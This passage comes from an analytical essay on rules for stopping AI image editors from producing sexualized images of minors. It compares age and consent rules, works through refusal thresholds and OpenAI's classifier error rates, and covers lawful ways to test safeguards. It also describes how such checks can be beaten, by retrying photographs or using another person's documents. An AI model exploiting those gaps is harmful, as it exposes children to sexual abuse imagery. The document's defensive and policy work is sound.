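The appearance rule is the easiest to apply. The operator needs only the finished picture, so the rule works the same way for edited photographs and invented people, and nobody has to hand over personal information. It blocks the sexualized picture in which the 30-year-old singer looks like a child. Moderators and police who later come across a picture usually have nothing else to go on, so the rule also blocks the pictures most likely to send them looking for a child who doesn't exist. Its great weakness is that it doesn't protect the girl at the bus stop, because she looks 22.

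The actual-age rule protects her because she is 17, a fact that no edit can change and that she can prove if she complains. The rule also doesn't treat a small build or a young face as a reason to refuse edits of women like Little Lupe. But it permits the singer's picture, does not apply to invented people, and is of little use before an edit if the operator has no evidence of age.

Under the either-age rule, the operator can refuse an edit without waiting for proof. A caption, a complaint and an estimate from the face can all raise or lower a single probability, and the operator refuses once that probability passes a threshold. In principle, the rule covers both the girl and the singer, but its results depend on where the threshold is set and how accurate the probabilities are.

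The consent rule rarely requires the operator to estimate anyone's age, and it protects the girl because nobody has verified her as a consenting adult. Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* applies similar reasoning to posts on its platforms. The company removes sexual imagery by default to keep out "non-consensual or underage content", because a moderator often can't tell from a picture whether the person consented or is an adult. The drawback of the consent rule is that adults have to prove their age and consent to get an edit of themselves.

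Verification requires more than a failure to object. In July 2026 Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let anyone who knew a public Instagram account's username make pictures of its owner's face, unless the owner had opted out. Meta withdrew the feature three days later, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). The talent agency CAA had called for "clear, documented consent", according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). A public account is not evidence that its owner has agreed to an edit or that she is an adult.

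### Choosing the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the person is or was a minor, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Refusing the edit does harm only if she was an adult, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Allowing it does harm only if she was a minor, so its expected cost is *pM*. The operator should refuse when allowing would cost more:

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

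If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, *M* = 99*F* and the threshold is 1%. At that threshold, the rule-writer would accept refusing 99 adults to keep one minor out of a sexual picture.

A rule-writer must judge the ratio between *F* and *M* herself, because nobody can measure either one and the formula doesn't supply the ratio. She can use the formula to check whether her cut-off for estimated age matches that judgement. Suppose that the software's errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and that the editor receives equal numbers of people of every age around the limit. The probability that someone with an estimated age of *e* is under 18 is then Φ((18 − *e*) / σ), so each threshold for that probability gives a lowest estimated age that the editor can accept.

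| How much worse a miss is | Threshold | Lowest accepted estimate, mean error 1.45 years | Lowest accepted estimate, mean error 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | 20.3 | 22.0 |
| 99 times | 1% | 22.2 | 25.3 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 23.6 | 27.7 |

These ages are probably too low for real use, because NIST's tests found more large errors than a normal curve would produce. The cut-off should also depend on the ages of the people in the photos, so an app that is popular in schools needs a higher one than an app whose users mostly upload pictures of people in their thirties.

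If the better software estimates that the girl at the bus stop is 22, the probability that she is a minor is 1.4%, so a 1% threshold narrowly blocks the edit. If it estimated 23, the probability would be 0.3% and the edit would go ahead. Her protection under the either-age rule therefore depends partly on luck, unless the operator has evidence of her age other than her face.

Other evidence changes the odds that she is a minor. If a school corridor appears in the background five times as often in pictures of minors as in pictures of adults, regardless of how old the person looks, it multiplies the odds by five and raises the probability from 1.4% to about 6.6%. A remark that she is in eleventh grade raises the probability almost to 100%. The user's assurance that she is 22 should hardly lower the probability.

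With no evidence of a person's age, the probability that they are a minor is the share of minors among the people in such requests. If that share is 5%, it exceeds the 1% threshold, and the operator has to refuse until it learns more. This is the same result as presuming that an unknown person may be a minor.

OpenAI makes a comparable choice about its own users. According to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), when it is unsure how old someone is, it gives them the under-18 version of ChatGPT and lets adults verify their age to get the full version. A mistaken default inconveniences an adult user, as a mistaken refusal does here.

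The threshold should also be higher for milder edits, such as putting someone in a low-cut evening dress. A rule-writer who thinks a miss is only nine times as bad as a false alarm for these edits would set the threshold at 10%.

### OpenAI's upload check in 2025

When OpenAI launched its image editor in March 2025, it banned edits to uploaded photorealistic images of children. The ban covered even harmless edits, which made it stricter in that respect than any of the four rules. OpenAI tuned the classifier that enforced the ban to label borderline cases as children.

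OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images. It correctly labeled 97% of the pictures of children (recall), and 80% of the pictures it labeled as children did show children (precision). For adults, recall was 77.6%. OpenAI doesn't explain how it determined the ages of the people in the test. If its staff judged them by eye, a 17-year-old who looks 22 would count as an adult, and the classifier would be marked correct for labeling them as one.

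Precision also depends on the mix of pictures. The test included more photographs of children (1,113) than of adults (919), which is unlikely in ordinary use. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 photographs of one person each, and 50 of those people are minors. The classifier would identify about 48 of the minors. It would fail to recognize 22.4% of the 950 adults as adults, and could flag up to 213 of them as children. The true figure would probably be close to 213, because the classifier failed to detect only 1% of photorealistic people in the test, so when it didn't recognize an adult as an adult, it must nearly always have labelled that person a child. Fewer than one flag in five would be correct, compared with four in five in OpenAI's test.

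By the same arithmetic, one or two of the roughly 740 people labeled "adult" would be minors. That average risk of about 0.2% is well below a 1% threshold, but the risk is much higher for anyone who looks about 20, because minors labeled "adult" are more likely to be teenagers who look adult than young children. If minors made up more than about a fifth of the people in the pictures, even the average risk would exceed 1%.

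These figures are now out of date. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company was checking the text, the uploaded pictures and the output with a model trained to reason about its content policies. It had also begun to judge its safeguards by whether a harmful picture would result, rather than whether a request matched a list of categories, and it ran several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors. The September card for Images 2.5 added the combined analysis of source image and prompt, which OpenAI uses to look for malicious edits.

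That addition matters for an age rule because a check on the upload alone has to treat every request about a child's photograph alike. A combined check can let a father remove a stranger from a picture of his daughter and still refuse to sexualize her. Neither 2026 card specifies whether OpenAI has lifted its ban on editing photographs of children, and neither gives error rates for age. OpenAI publishes test results for sexual content as a whole, which don't show how often the checks miss a teenager who looks adult.

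Developers who build their own editors may have weaker protection than they expect. OpenAI offers them a standalone moderation tool that checks text and images, but OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that the tool's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. A developer who relied on that category alone would have no check on the age of anyone in a photograph.

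### Refusing an edit and reporting a user

A wrong report does much more harm than a wrong refusal, so the same formula gives a higher threshold for reporting than for refusing. If a wrong report were as bad as a missed one, the reporting threshold would be 50%. A rule-writer might choose a lower figure because a missed report can leave a child in danger, but the figure should still be far above 1%.

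If every user in the example with 1,000 photographs had asked for a sexualized edit, refusing all 261 flagged requests would be reasonable. But reporting all of them as attempts to sexualize a child would produce more than four wrong reports for each correct one. A case is reportable when it involves sexual content, or a request for it, and there is good reason to think that the person is a minor. A photograph of a child is not reportable in itself.

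Image companies already have a person review flagged content before they report it. McDowell (2026) explains in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that staff at Runway, which makes AI video software, review all flagged content by hand and report only confirmed CSAM. Runway sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. Under its *Child Safety Policy* (2026), the video company Invideo also requires human review before it makes a final decision, and it reports requests for prohibited content as well as the content itself. OpenAI reports uploads and requests too, and bans the accounts, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025).

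Reporting the requests users make to an image editor makes sense, because a successful refusal leaves no output to report. But it also makes a mistake about age more dangerous. If a man asks for a lingerie picture of his 25-year-old wife, who looks 16, he may have broken a consent rule, but a report that he tried to sexualize a child would be false.

Closing an account is a third decision, with its own standard. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company removes content that exploits children whatever the user's motive, but may leave the account open if the user shared it without malice, for example to raise awareness. Meta reports apparent child exploitation to NCMEC.

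*Facebook moderators 'err on the side of an adult'* (Peters) reports that Facebook has told its moderators to do this when they are uncertain about age in possible abuse photographs. Activists replied that this did too little to protect children. Using the same instruction to decide which edits to refuse would be indefensible, because it would leave the girl at the bus stop unprotected. It is easier to defend as a rule for deciding what to report, but it leaves out many older teenagers whom the police could help. It also can't override the law, which requires American companies to report CSAM when they find it, even if weighing the harms suggests they shouldn't.

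### What companies' published rules cover

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years older. xAI's current policy, from August 2026, appears under the name SpaceXSI (2026). Meta has separate rules for child exploitation and for intimate images of adults. Both apply to what people post, whatever software they used. Luma AI, which makes image and video generators, has a *Content Policy*.

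| Company | Wording on children | Wording on real people of any age |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bars "sexualisation of anyone under 18" and CSAM, "whether or not any portion is AI generated" | Bars "non-consensual intimate content" |
| Google | Bars content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation" | Bars content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery, and sexually explicit content |
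| Meta | Covers real minors and "non-real depictions with a human likeness" | Bars intimate images when there is a sign that consent is missing |
| SpaceXSI | Bars "sexualizing or exploiting children" | Bars altering a real person's image to show them "in an intimate or sexual context" |
| Invideo | Bars "sexualised edits of a real minor" and sexual content about children who do not exist, drawings included | Bars all sexually explicit content |
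| Luma AI | Bars CSAM, with minors defined as people under 18 | Requires "explicit, freely given, and documented consent" for sexualized depictions |

None of the wording in the table specifies whether to use the person's age when the photograph was taken or when it is edited. OpenAI and Invideo set the limit at 18, but a woman of 27 whose photograph shows her at 14 is no longer "under 18", and a user could argue that she is not "a real minor". Google and SpaceXSI don't define a child, so their moderators would have to decide whether the word refers to actual or apparent age.

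Invideo's policy is the most useful model for a rule-writer. It lists edits of real photographs separately from invented children, so it covers actual age and apparent age without making either depend on the other. The singer's picture would fall under the part on children who don't exist. The policy also covers sexualization through pose, framing, clothing or captions, even without nudity, which would include most of Grok's bikini edits of teenagers. Users may not make an avatar of anyone under 18, even with a parent's consent.

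xAI's earlier policy barred "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", as the older xAI text puts it. The 2026 version keeps a ban of that kind and adds the clause on intimate or sexual contexts, which reaches pictures that fall well short of pornography. Like X's restriction on edits of real people in revealing clothing, it doesn't depend on age. The clause appears in a list of ways to violate someone's privacy or right of publicity, so an adult who edits her own photograph could argue that she has violated neither.

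Meta's rule on intimate images of adults covers only images that meet three conditions. The image must be non-commercial and come from a private setting, it must show nudity, sexual activity or a sexually suggestive pose, and there must be a sign that consent is missing, such as a vengeful caption, a news report or a complaint from the person shown. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* applies the rule to AI-generated images too, but the conditions fit leaked photographs better than edits. If someone makes a fake nude from a picture of a 17-year-old girl at a bus stop, it is unclear whether the image comes from a private setting. The rule on child exploitation would be a better basis for removing it, but only if someone told Meta her age.

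The last clause of Google's policy lets the company make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the benefits to the public outweigh the harm. As worded, the clause applies to everything above it, including the ban on child sexual exploitation. Google may never have used it that way, but a rule-writer who borrows such a clause should exclude sexualized edits of minors from it.

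Consent clauses can also be too broad. In July 2025 OpenAI told users that they could not edit pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent, according to a copy of its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025). Read literally, this rule would forbid repairing a photograph of a dead grandparent. The 2026 policy forbids using a person's likeness without consent only where this could confuse people about what is authentic.

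### Nine cases

The next table applies the four rules to nine requests. It assumes appearance checks make no mistakes and have no age buffer, the either-age rule has a 1% threshold, and the operator knows nothing about the person except what the row or picture shows. It treats the dance-costume picture as a sexualized edit to show what happens if a rule has only one category.

| Request | Appearance rule | Actual-age rule | Either-age rule | Consent rule | Right decision |
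|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized edit of a 17-year-old who looks 22, requested by a classmate | Allow | Refuse only if the operator learns her age | Refuse, narrowly | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sexualized edit of a verified adult's own photograph from age 14, with an output that looks adult | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Dance-costume picture from the headshot of a 25-year-old who looks 16 and has proved her age | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
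| Birthday card that shows a grandfather as a schoolboy | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Sexualized edit that makes a 30-year-old singer look like a child | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sexualized edit of a 30-year-old's own recent photograph, without proof of age or identity | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse until she provides proof |
| Sexualized picture of an invented person who looks like a child | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
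| Sexualized edit of a verified, consenting adult who is standing next to a ten-year-old | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sexualized cartoon made from a photograph of a 15-year-old | Depends on the drawing | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The adult with a photograph of herself at 14 exposes a gap in the consent rule, which otherwise works well. She agrees to the edit and nobody in the output looks like a child, so it is fair to ask who is wronged. But American law covers a sexually explicit edit made from an image of someone as a minor, however old she is now. There is also a practical problem. The operator can verify that the woman is 30, but her current face is a poor guide to whether an old photograph shows her or her daughter. An editor that accepts childhood photographs from verified adults would therefore give anyone with an adult's documents a way to sexualize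 a child.

Three of the rules give the wrong result for the 25-year-old who looks 16, even though she has proved her age. A dance costume is at the mild end of what could be called sexualized, so the rule should treat such edits separately and let proof of age decide them. She should still expect a refusal for nudity or sexual conduct, because UK law may treat the result as a picture of a child based on the impression it gives, and her proof of age won't be attached to the file.

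Applying each rule to everyone in the picture would block the sexual edit of the adult beside the ten-year-old. If the rules covered only the person being edited, that edit would go ahead and a real child would appear in a sexual picture. The user can still crop the child out and try again. Applying the rules to everyone would be a mistake for harmless edits. OpenAI's 2025 classifier labelled every group of adults and children as a child, so the ban on editing children's photographs extended to most family pictures.

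Cartoons are hard for the appearance rule because many drawing styles give adults large eyes and small chins. Software trained on photographs may not help. OpenAI's 2025 figures imply that its classifier wrongly labelled about 270 test images as photorealistic children. At most about 206 of those can have been photographs of adults, so roughly 60 or more must have been drawings, renderings or other images without a photorealistic person. An editor that starts from a photograph can avoid this by judging the 15-year-old's age from the photograph before it draws anything.

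The main drawback of the consent rule is that it refuses the 30-year-old without proof, the only case where that rule alone refuses. The other rules would give her the picture, but they would also give it to her former boyfriend if he uploaded the same photograph and pretended to be her.

### A model wording

The consent rule comes closest to the right decisions if it also covers childhood photographs and has a separate standard for milder edits. An operator could write it like this:

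1. A sexualized edit adds nudity, sexual conduct, or sexually suggestive clothing or posing to a person's image, in any style, including drawings.
2. The editor refuses a sexualized edit if anyone in the output looks under 18, whatever their actual age.
3. The editor refuses a sexualized edit if there is more than a 1% chance that any real person in the picture was under 18 when the source image was taken. Nobody's consent changes this.
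4. The editor refuses a sexualized edit of a real person unless the operator has verified that the person is an adult and agrees to the edit.
5. Some clothing and poses are ordinary fashion for adults but unsuitable for children. The editor refuses these edits if there is more than a 10% chance that the person was under 18 in the source image. Reliable proof of age at that date lifts the refusal.
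6. The editor does not refuse any other edit because someone in the picture is, or looks, under 18.
7. The operator records an unknown age as unknown. It reports a user when a trained reviewer finds an apparent attempt to sexualize a minor, and whenever the law requires a report.

The definition in clause 1 mentions clothing and posing because many of the Grok edits involved no nudity. It also mentions drawings because a cartoon of a girl still humiliates her if everyone at school recognizes her.

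Clause 2 prohibits the singer's picture and all sexualized images of invented children. The words "whatever their actual age" prevent a moderator from restoring the singer's picture after she proves she is 30.

The date in clause 3 is the date of the photograph, so the clause covers both current minors and adults in pictures from their childhood. It makes no exception for consent because a 17-year-old may sincerely agree, and so may an adult who uploads an old picture. An operator that requires verified consent mainly has to check when the photograph was taken. The clause matters much more for an operator that drops clause 4 and takes users' word about consent, but that operator would have to judge age from the face and the context, and would miss many teenagers who look well over 22.

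Clause 4 protects the girl at the bus stop when nobody knows her age, and adults for their own sake. It requires agreement to the particular edit because someone who agrees to a swimsuit picture has not agreed to a nude one. Operators that bar all sexualized edits of real people can end this clause after "a real person".

The 10% threshold in clause 5 lets most adults use ordinary fashion editing without showing proof of age. It will also let through some teenagers who look adult, including the girl at the bus stop if her face is the only evidence of her age. Clause 5, unlike clause 2, lifts the refusal when the person proves their age, so that a young-looking woman can still sell swimwear or advertise a dance class.

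Clause 6 is there because a cautious operator would otherwise tend to refuse every picture of a child, as OpenAI did at first. Families would then be unable to repair old prints of children, and the children in them would gain very little.

Clause 7 keeps the low threshold for refusing an edit from also becoming the threshold for accusing someone. If the editor refuses to make a lingerie picture because the woman might be 17, the record should show doubt about her age, not a finding that she is a child, because a reviewer or police officer who reads it later may have no other information.

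## Testing the rule and correcting its errors

Requesting the forbidden pictures from an AI editor and counting how many it makes would test these clauses most directly, but for pictures of children that test would usually be a crime. An operator therefore has to test the parts of the rule on lawful material and judge how far the results apply to the whole rule.

### What the law lets a developer test

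*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) states that attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States, regardless of the tester's intent or whether the attempt succeeds. Federal law has no exception for companies or researchers who test their own models (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but a state exemption doesn't prevent federal prosecution.

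Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress should pass a narrow protection for testers. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute them, as it did for good-faith computer security research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Some people fear that offenders would pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. A Senate bill from July 2025 would give conditional civil immunity to companies that screen their training data under a federal framework, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would not protect anyone who tests what a finished model can produce.

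The UK has created a way to authorise such testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies were "legally blocked" from it or faced serious legal risk, so developers could not check whether their safeguards worked. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allow the Secretary of State to make regulations giving authorised testers a defence. The defence can cover offences involving indecent photographs of children and the offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult. One authorisation could therefore cover tests of both the age clauses and the consent clause.

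That power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but nobody can test under it until Parliament approves the regulations and the Secretary of State authorises each tester. Ministers can charge fees, attach conditions and make it an offence to break them. The government also planned an expert group to prevent leaks of illegal material and support the researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). A British authorisation would not protect a tester from prosecution in the United States.

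### Testing each part on lawful images

Without an authorisation, an operator can still learn a good deal from four separate tests.

| Part of the rule | Lawful test material | What the test leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Age check on the source image | Ordinary photographs of minors and adults who agreed to take part, with documented ages | How the check handles blurred or old pictures, unless the set includes them |
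| Age check on the output | Harmless edits of those photographs, some of which make people look older or younger | Whether sexual content changes the estimate |
| Sexual-content check | Sexual images of consenting adults who clearly look adult, and harmless pictures of swimmers and dancers | Whether the check works as well when the person is a minor |
| Joint decision | Requests sent with the image model disconnected, so the only possible result is "allow" or "refuse" | How the checks work together on a real teenager's photograph |

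A child's public social media account is a poor source of test photographs. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) used public pictures of a celebrity child, and the researchers later wrote that they would ideally have sought consent from the child and a parent. An operator should ask the child and a parent for consent, confirm the child's birth date from a document, and record the date of each photograph.

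Images used for the sexual-content check should show only adults who look well over 18. A young-looking adult's consent would not remove the legal risk, because UK law may treat an edited picture of them as a picture of a child.

To test the joint decision without pairing a child's photograph with a sexual request, a tester can use a photograph of a consenting adult and attach evidence that she is a minor, such as a caption giving her school year. If the system refuses, it probably used the evidence, but the tester should repeat the request without the caption to confirm this. If the system answers "allow", the tester has found a miss without any picture being made. A lawyer should still review the test because American law offers little protection.

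The same study used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM, which suggests a lawful way to test the whole editor. An operator could configure a test copy to refuse to add glasses to anyone under 18, then run it on the consented photographs. This would show whether evidence about the source image reaches the output check, although adding glasses changes a picture far less than a sexualized edit does.

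Results for the separate checks also limit what the joint miss rate can be. If the editor refuses only when both checks raise a flag, a miss by either one lets the edit through:

larger of the two miss rates ≤ joint miss rate ≤ sum of the two miss rates

Suppose the age check misses 2% of minors and the sexual-content check misses 3% of sexualized edits. The joint rule then misses between 3% and 5% of sexualized edits of minors, however the errors are related. But this holds only if both rates also apply to those edits, and nobody could test the checks on them.

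An operator would be wrong to assume that two parts of a rule that pass tests separately will work together. Research on image models gives a reason for caution. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary results, a model could still draw a child wearing glasses after automatic filtering had removed about 94% of the images of a concept such as children from its training data. Her team was studying what a model can draw, not whether an editor refuses a request.

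Kale, Portnoff and colleagues warn in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that test prompts may not reflect what offenders do, and that no public benchmark exists for comparing safeguards.

Suriyakumar and colleagues test models without generating images. They feed random noise into a model and measure its internal responses to detect whether someone has specialized it with an add-on trained on CSAM. This can help a website decide which add-ons to host, but it does not measure whether a general-purpose editor would refuse a sexualized edit of the girl at the bus stop, since that edit may not require such an add-on.

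Even a careful test can produce illegal material by accident. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the industry group Tech Coalition, advises companies to agree on a reporting procedure before testing. The group has created a template for telling NCMEC that a picture came from a test, so that investigators don't look for a suspect or victim as they would in an ordinary case.

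### Choosing the people in the test set

Each photograph needs two age labels. The actual age comes from a document and the date of the photograph, and the apparent age comes from the guesses of a group of people who don't know the actual age. The operator also needs apparent-age labels for harmless edited versions.

Random recruitment would find few people whose actual and apparent ages conflict. If one 17-year-old in 20 looked 21 or older, an operator would have to recruit about 6,000 to find 300 who did. The operator should deliberately search for such people and for adults who look like minors. It should select them using human guesses of their age, because choosing people whom its own software had misjudged would build the software's failure into the test.

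An operator can test the other conflict, in which an adult is made to look like a child, with harmless edits of consenting adults. The edits make the volunteers look ten years old in ordinary clothes. If the output check doesn't detect the childlike appearance, it would probably also miss an edit that made the singer look like a child.

Overall accuracy can hide both conflicts. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 requests for sexualized edits, and every adult pictured has proved her age and agreed. The right decision is to refuse if the person is a minor or looks like one in the output. The table compares a perfect check of apparent age with a perfect check of actual age.

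| Person and output | Requests | Right decisions by apparent age | Right decisions by actual age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor who looks like a minor | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Minor who looks like an adult | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Adult who looks like a minor | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Adult who looks like an adult | 8,950 | 8,950 | 8,950 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,950 (99.5%) | 9,950 (99.5%) |

Both tests are 99.5% accurate, but one misses every minor who looks adult and the other allows every sexualized childlike edit. An editor that allowed everything would still be 89.5% accurate. The operator should therefore report a separate miss rate for each row where the right decision is to refuse, and a false-alarm rate for consenting adults, including those who look young in ordinary pictures.

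The test should also split the results by year of age, sex and skin tone, because age estimators make different errors for different groups. Participants can report their own skin tone or have someone measure it in person, since photographs don't show it reliably.

### How many cases are enough

A test with no misses does not prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

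(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n* when *n* is large.

If the operator tests 300 cases and finds no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a miss. Even one or two misses raise the bound considerably.

| Misses found | Upper bound with 300 cases | Upper bound with 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
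| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |

The test cases have to be independent. Ten photographs each of 30 teenagers are not 300 independent cases, because software that misjudges a teenager's age in one photograph will probably misjudge it in the others. Using one photograph per person avoids this problem.

The bound also applies only to the kind of people tested. Finding no errors among 300 people aged 13 is almost no evidence about 17-year-olds. If the operator wants a 1% bound for 17-year-olds of each sex in three skin-tone groups, it needs six groups of 300, or 1,800 people. Adding 16-year-olds doubles that to 3,600, and a 0.1% bound for every group would take 36,000. Most operators will have to accept the looser bound for small groups.

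For teenagers like the girl at the bus stop, a larger sample would mostly confirm that the age check fails. With the better software, the 1% threshold in the model wording meant accepting only age estimates of 22.2 or higher. Under the same assumptions, that software would accept about 46% of 17-year-olds who look 22, or roughly 137 out of 300. Her main protection is the clause that requires a verified, consenting adult, so the operator should test that verification as rigorously as the age check, for example by asking volunteers to present other volunteers' documents.

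### OpenAI's results for Images 2.5

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, 0.52% of prompts produced an unsafe image that the system would have shown to the user. The figure was 1.04% for a smaller version of the model and 2.07% for Images 2.0.

OpenAI does not state how many prompts it used, but every percentage in the category fits a total of 193, with one and two unsafe images for the two new models and four for Images 2.0. If that is right, the 95% upper bounds on the new models' rates are about 2.4% and 3.2%, and the apparent fourfold improvement over Images 2.0 is a difference of three images. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the rate of unsafe images shown.

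OpenAI points out that the rates don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts were deliberately difficult, and warns that its automated labels may contain errors. The published tests include no set of harmless requests, so an editor that refused everything would have had a perfect score for unsafe images.

OpenAI does not report results by age. It counts "compromising depictions of real people" in an "Other" category with religious satire and "image-based requests", so edits of uploaded photographs may not appear in the sexual category. The unsafe rates for "Other" were 1.64% and 1.53% for the two new models, but OpenAI gives no separate rate for real people.

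Readers can't tell whether any of the 193 prompts came with a photograph of a 17-year-old who looks 22. The 0.52% figure would be possible even if the editor missed every such case.

Kale and colleagues warn that openness about safeguards can help offenders find vulnerable models, and a table showing which teenagers' photographs most often pass could help them choose victims. That seems to me a good reason to keep the most detailed breakdowns private, but it doesn't justify leaving out the number of cases, whether the test covered minors who look adult, or an upper bound for that group. An outside auditor could see the withheld breakdowns, though Kale and colleagues note that companies may have little incentive to allow this.

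Tech Coalition makes the fair point that a developer that tests harder will find more failures, so ranking companies by failure counts rewards those that test least. It also advises readers to treat missing context as a limit on what the results can support. This applies to the Images 2.5 figures.

### Complaints from people in the photographs

Once an editor is in use, a confirmed complaint from a victim shows that the rule missed a case. Complaints don't measure how often the rule misses cases, because many victims never learn of the picture or never report it. An editor may receive no complaints because its rule is good or because its complaint form is hard to find.

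For each confirmed miss, the operator should use its records to find which part failed. If the software estimated a 17-year-old's age as 23, a slightly higher age cut-off might stop her case but not the next one. If a caption gave her school year but the age check never received it, engineers can fix that. If someone passed the consent check with another woman's document, changing the age cut-off would not help.

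The operator can test the rule and correct its errors using a record of the estimated age, the available evidence and the decision, without keeping the sexualized picture. According to Mithani, American companies must preserve for a year what they report to NCMEC, but that duty exists to help investigators, and the operator shouldn't test the rule on the preserved material.

### Appeals without a store of documents

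Suppose the 25-year-old who looks 16 appeals after the editor refuses to put her in a dance costume. The operator, or a separate company working for it, can use an identity document and a live recording to check how old she was in the source image. It then records "adult at the date of the photograph", the date of the check and the method, and deletes everything else, including any measurements of her face.

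However, she has to repeat the check for each new photograph, because the operator has kept nothing it could use to recognize her. It could offer to store a face template for people who don't want to repeat the check, but it shouldn't require one. Deletion also prevents anyone from reviewing old decisions for false documents, which is another reason to test the check regularly with volunteers.

British operators may later have to keep more records, because the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to require online services to verify the age and consent of people shown in pornography. A dated record of the result might satisfy such a requirement, depending on the regulations.

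If an adult who was mistaken for a child appeals successfully, the operator should lift the refusal and correct any note on her account suggesting that she is a child. If it has already reported her or another user because of that mistake, it should send a correction. The ban on sexualized pictures in which she looks like a child still applies.

The consented test set gives a better estimate of false alarms than the share of appeals that succeed. That share is skewed because adults who have documents at hand are more likely to appeal than adults who don't, and minors have little reason to try.

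### Signs that the rule is failing

An operator can find some problems before anyone complains. If approved edits cluster just above the lowest accepted age, users may be trying different photographs until one passes. Even a small miss rate matters when users can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 18% of the time. The operator should therefore count repeated attempts across a user's requests and check the next request more closely after a refusal.

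A sudden fall in refusals after a software update is another warning, especially if users' requests haven't changed. So is a rise in the number of decisions that reviewers reverse. Reviewers can find false alarms by checking refused requests. To find misses, which the editor allowed, they can sample approved requests and check the source images and text for overlooked captions or school badges.

The operator should repeat the full test after every change to the image model, the age check or the consent check, using some photographs its engineers have never seen. It should decide in advance what result would make it withdraw a feature. If an update lets through more sexualized edits of adult-looking minors, the operator can refuse all sexualized edits of real people until it has found the cause, while leaving harmless edits available.
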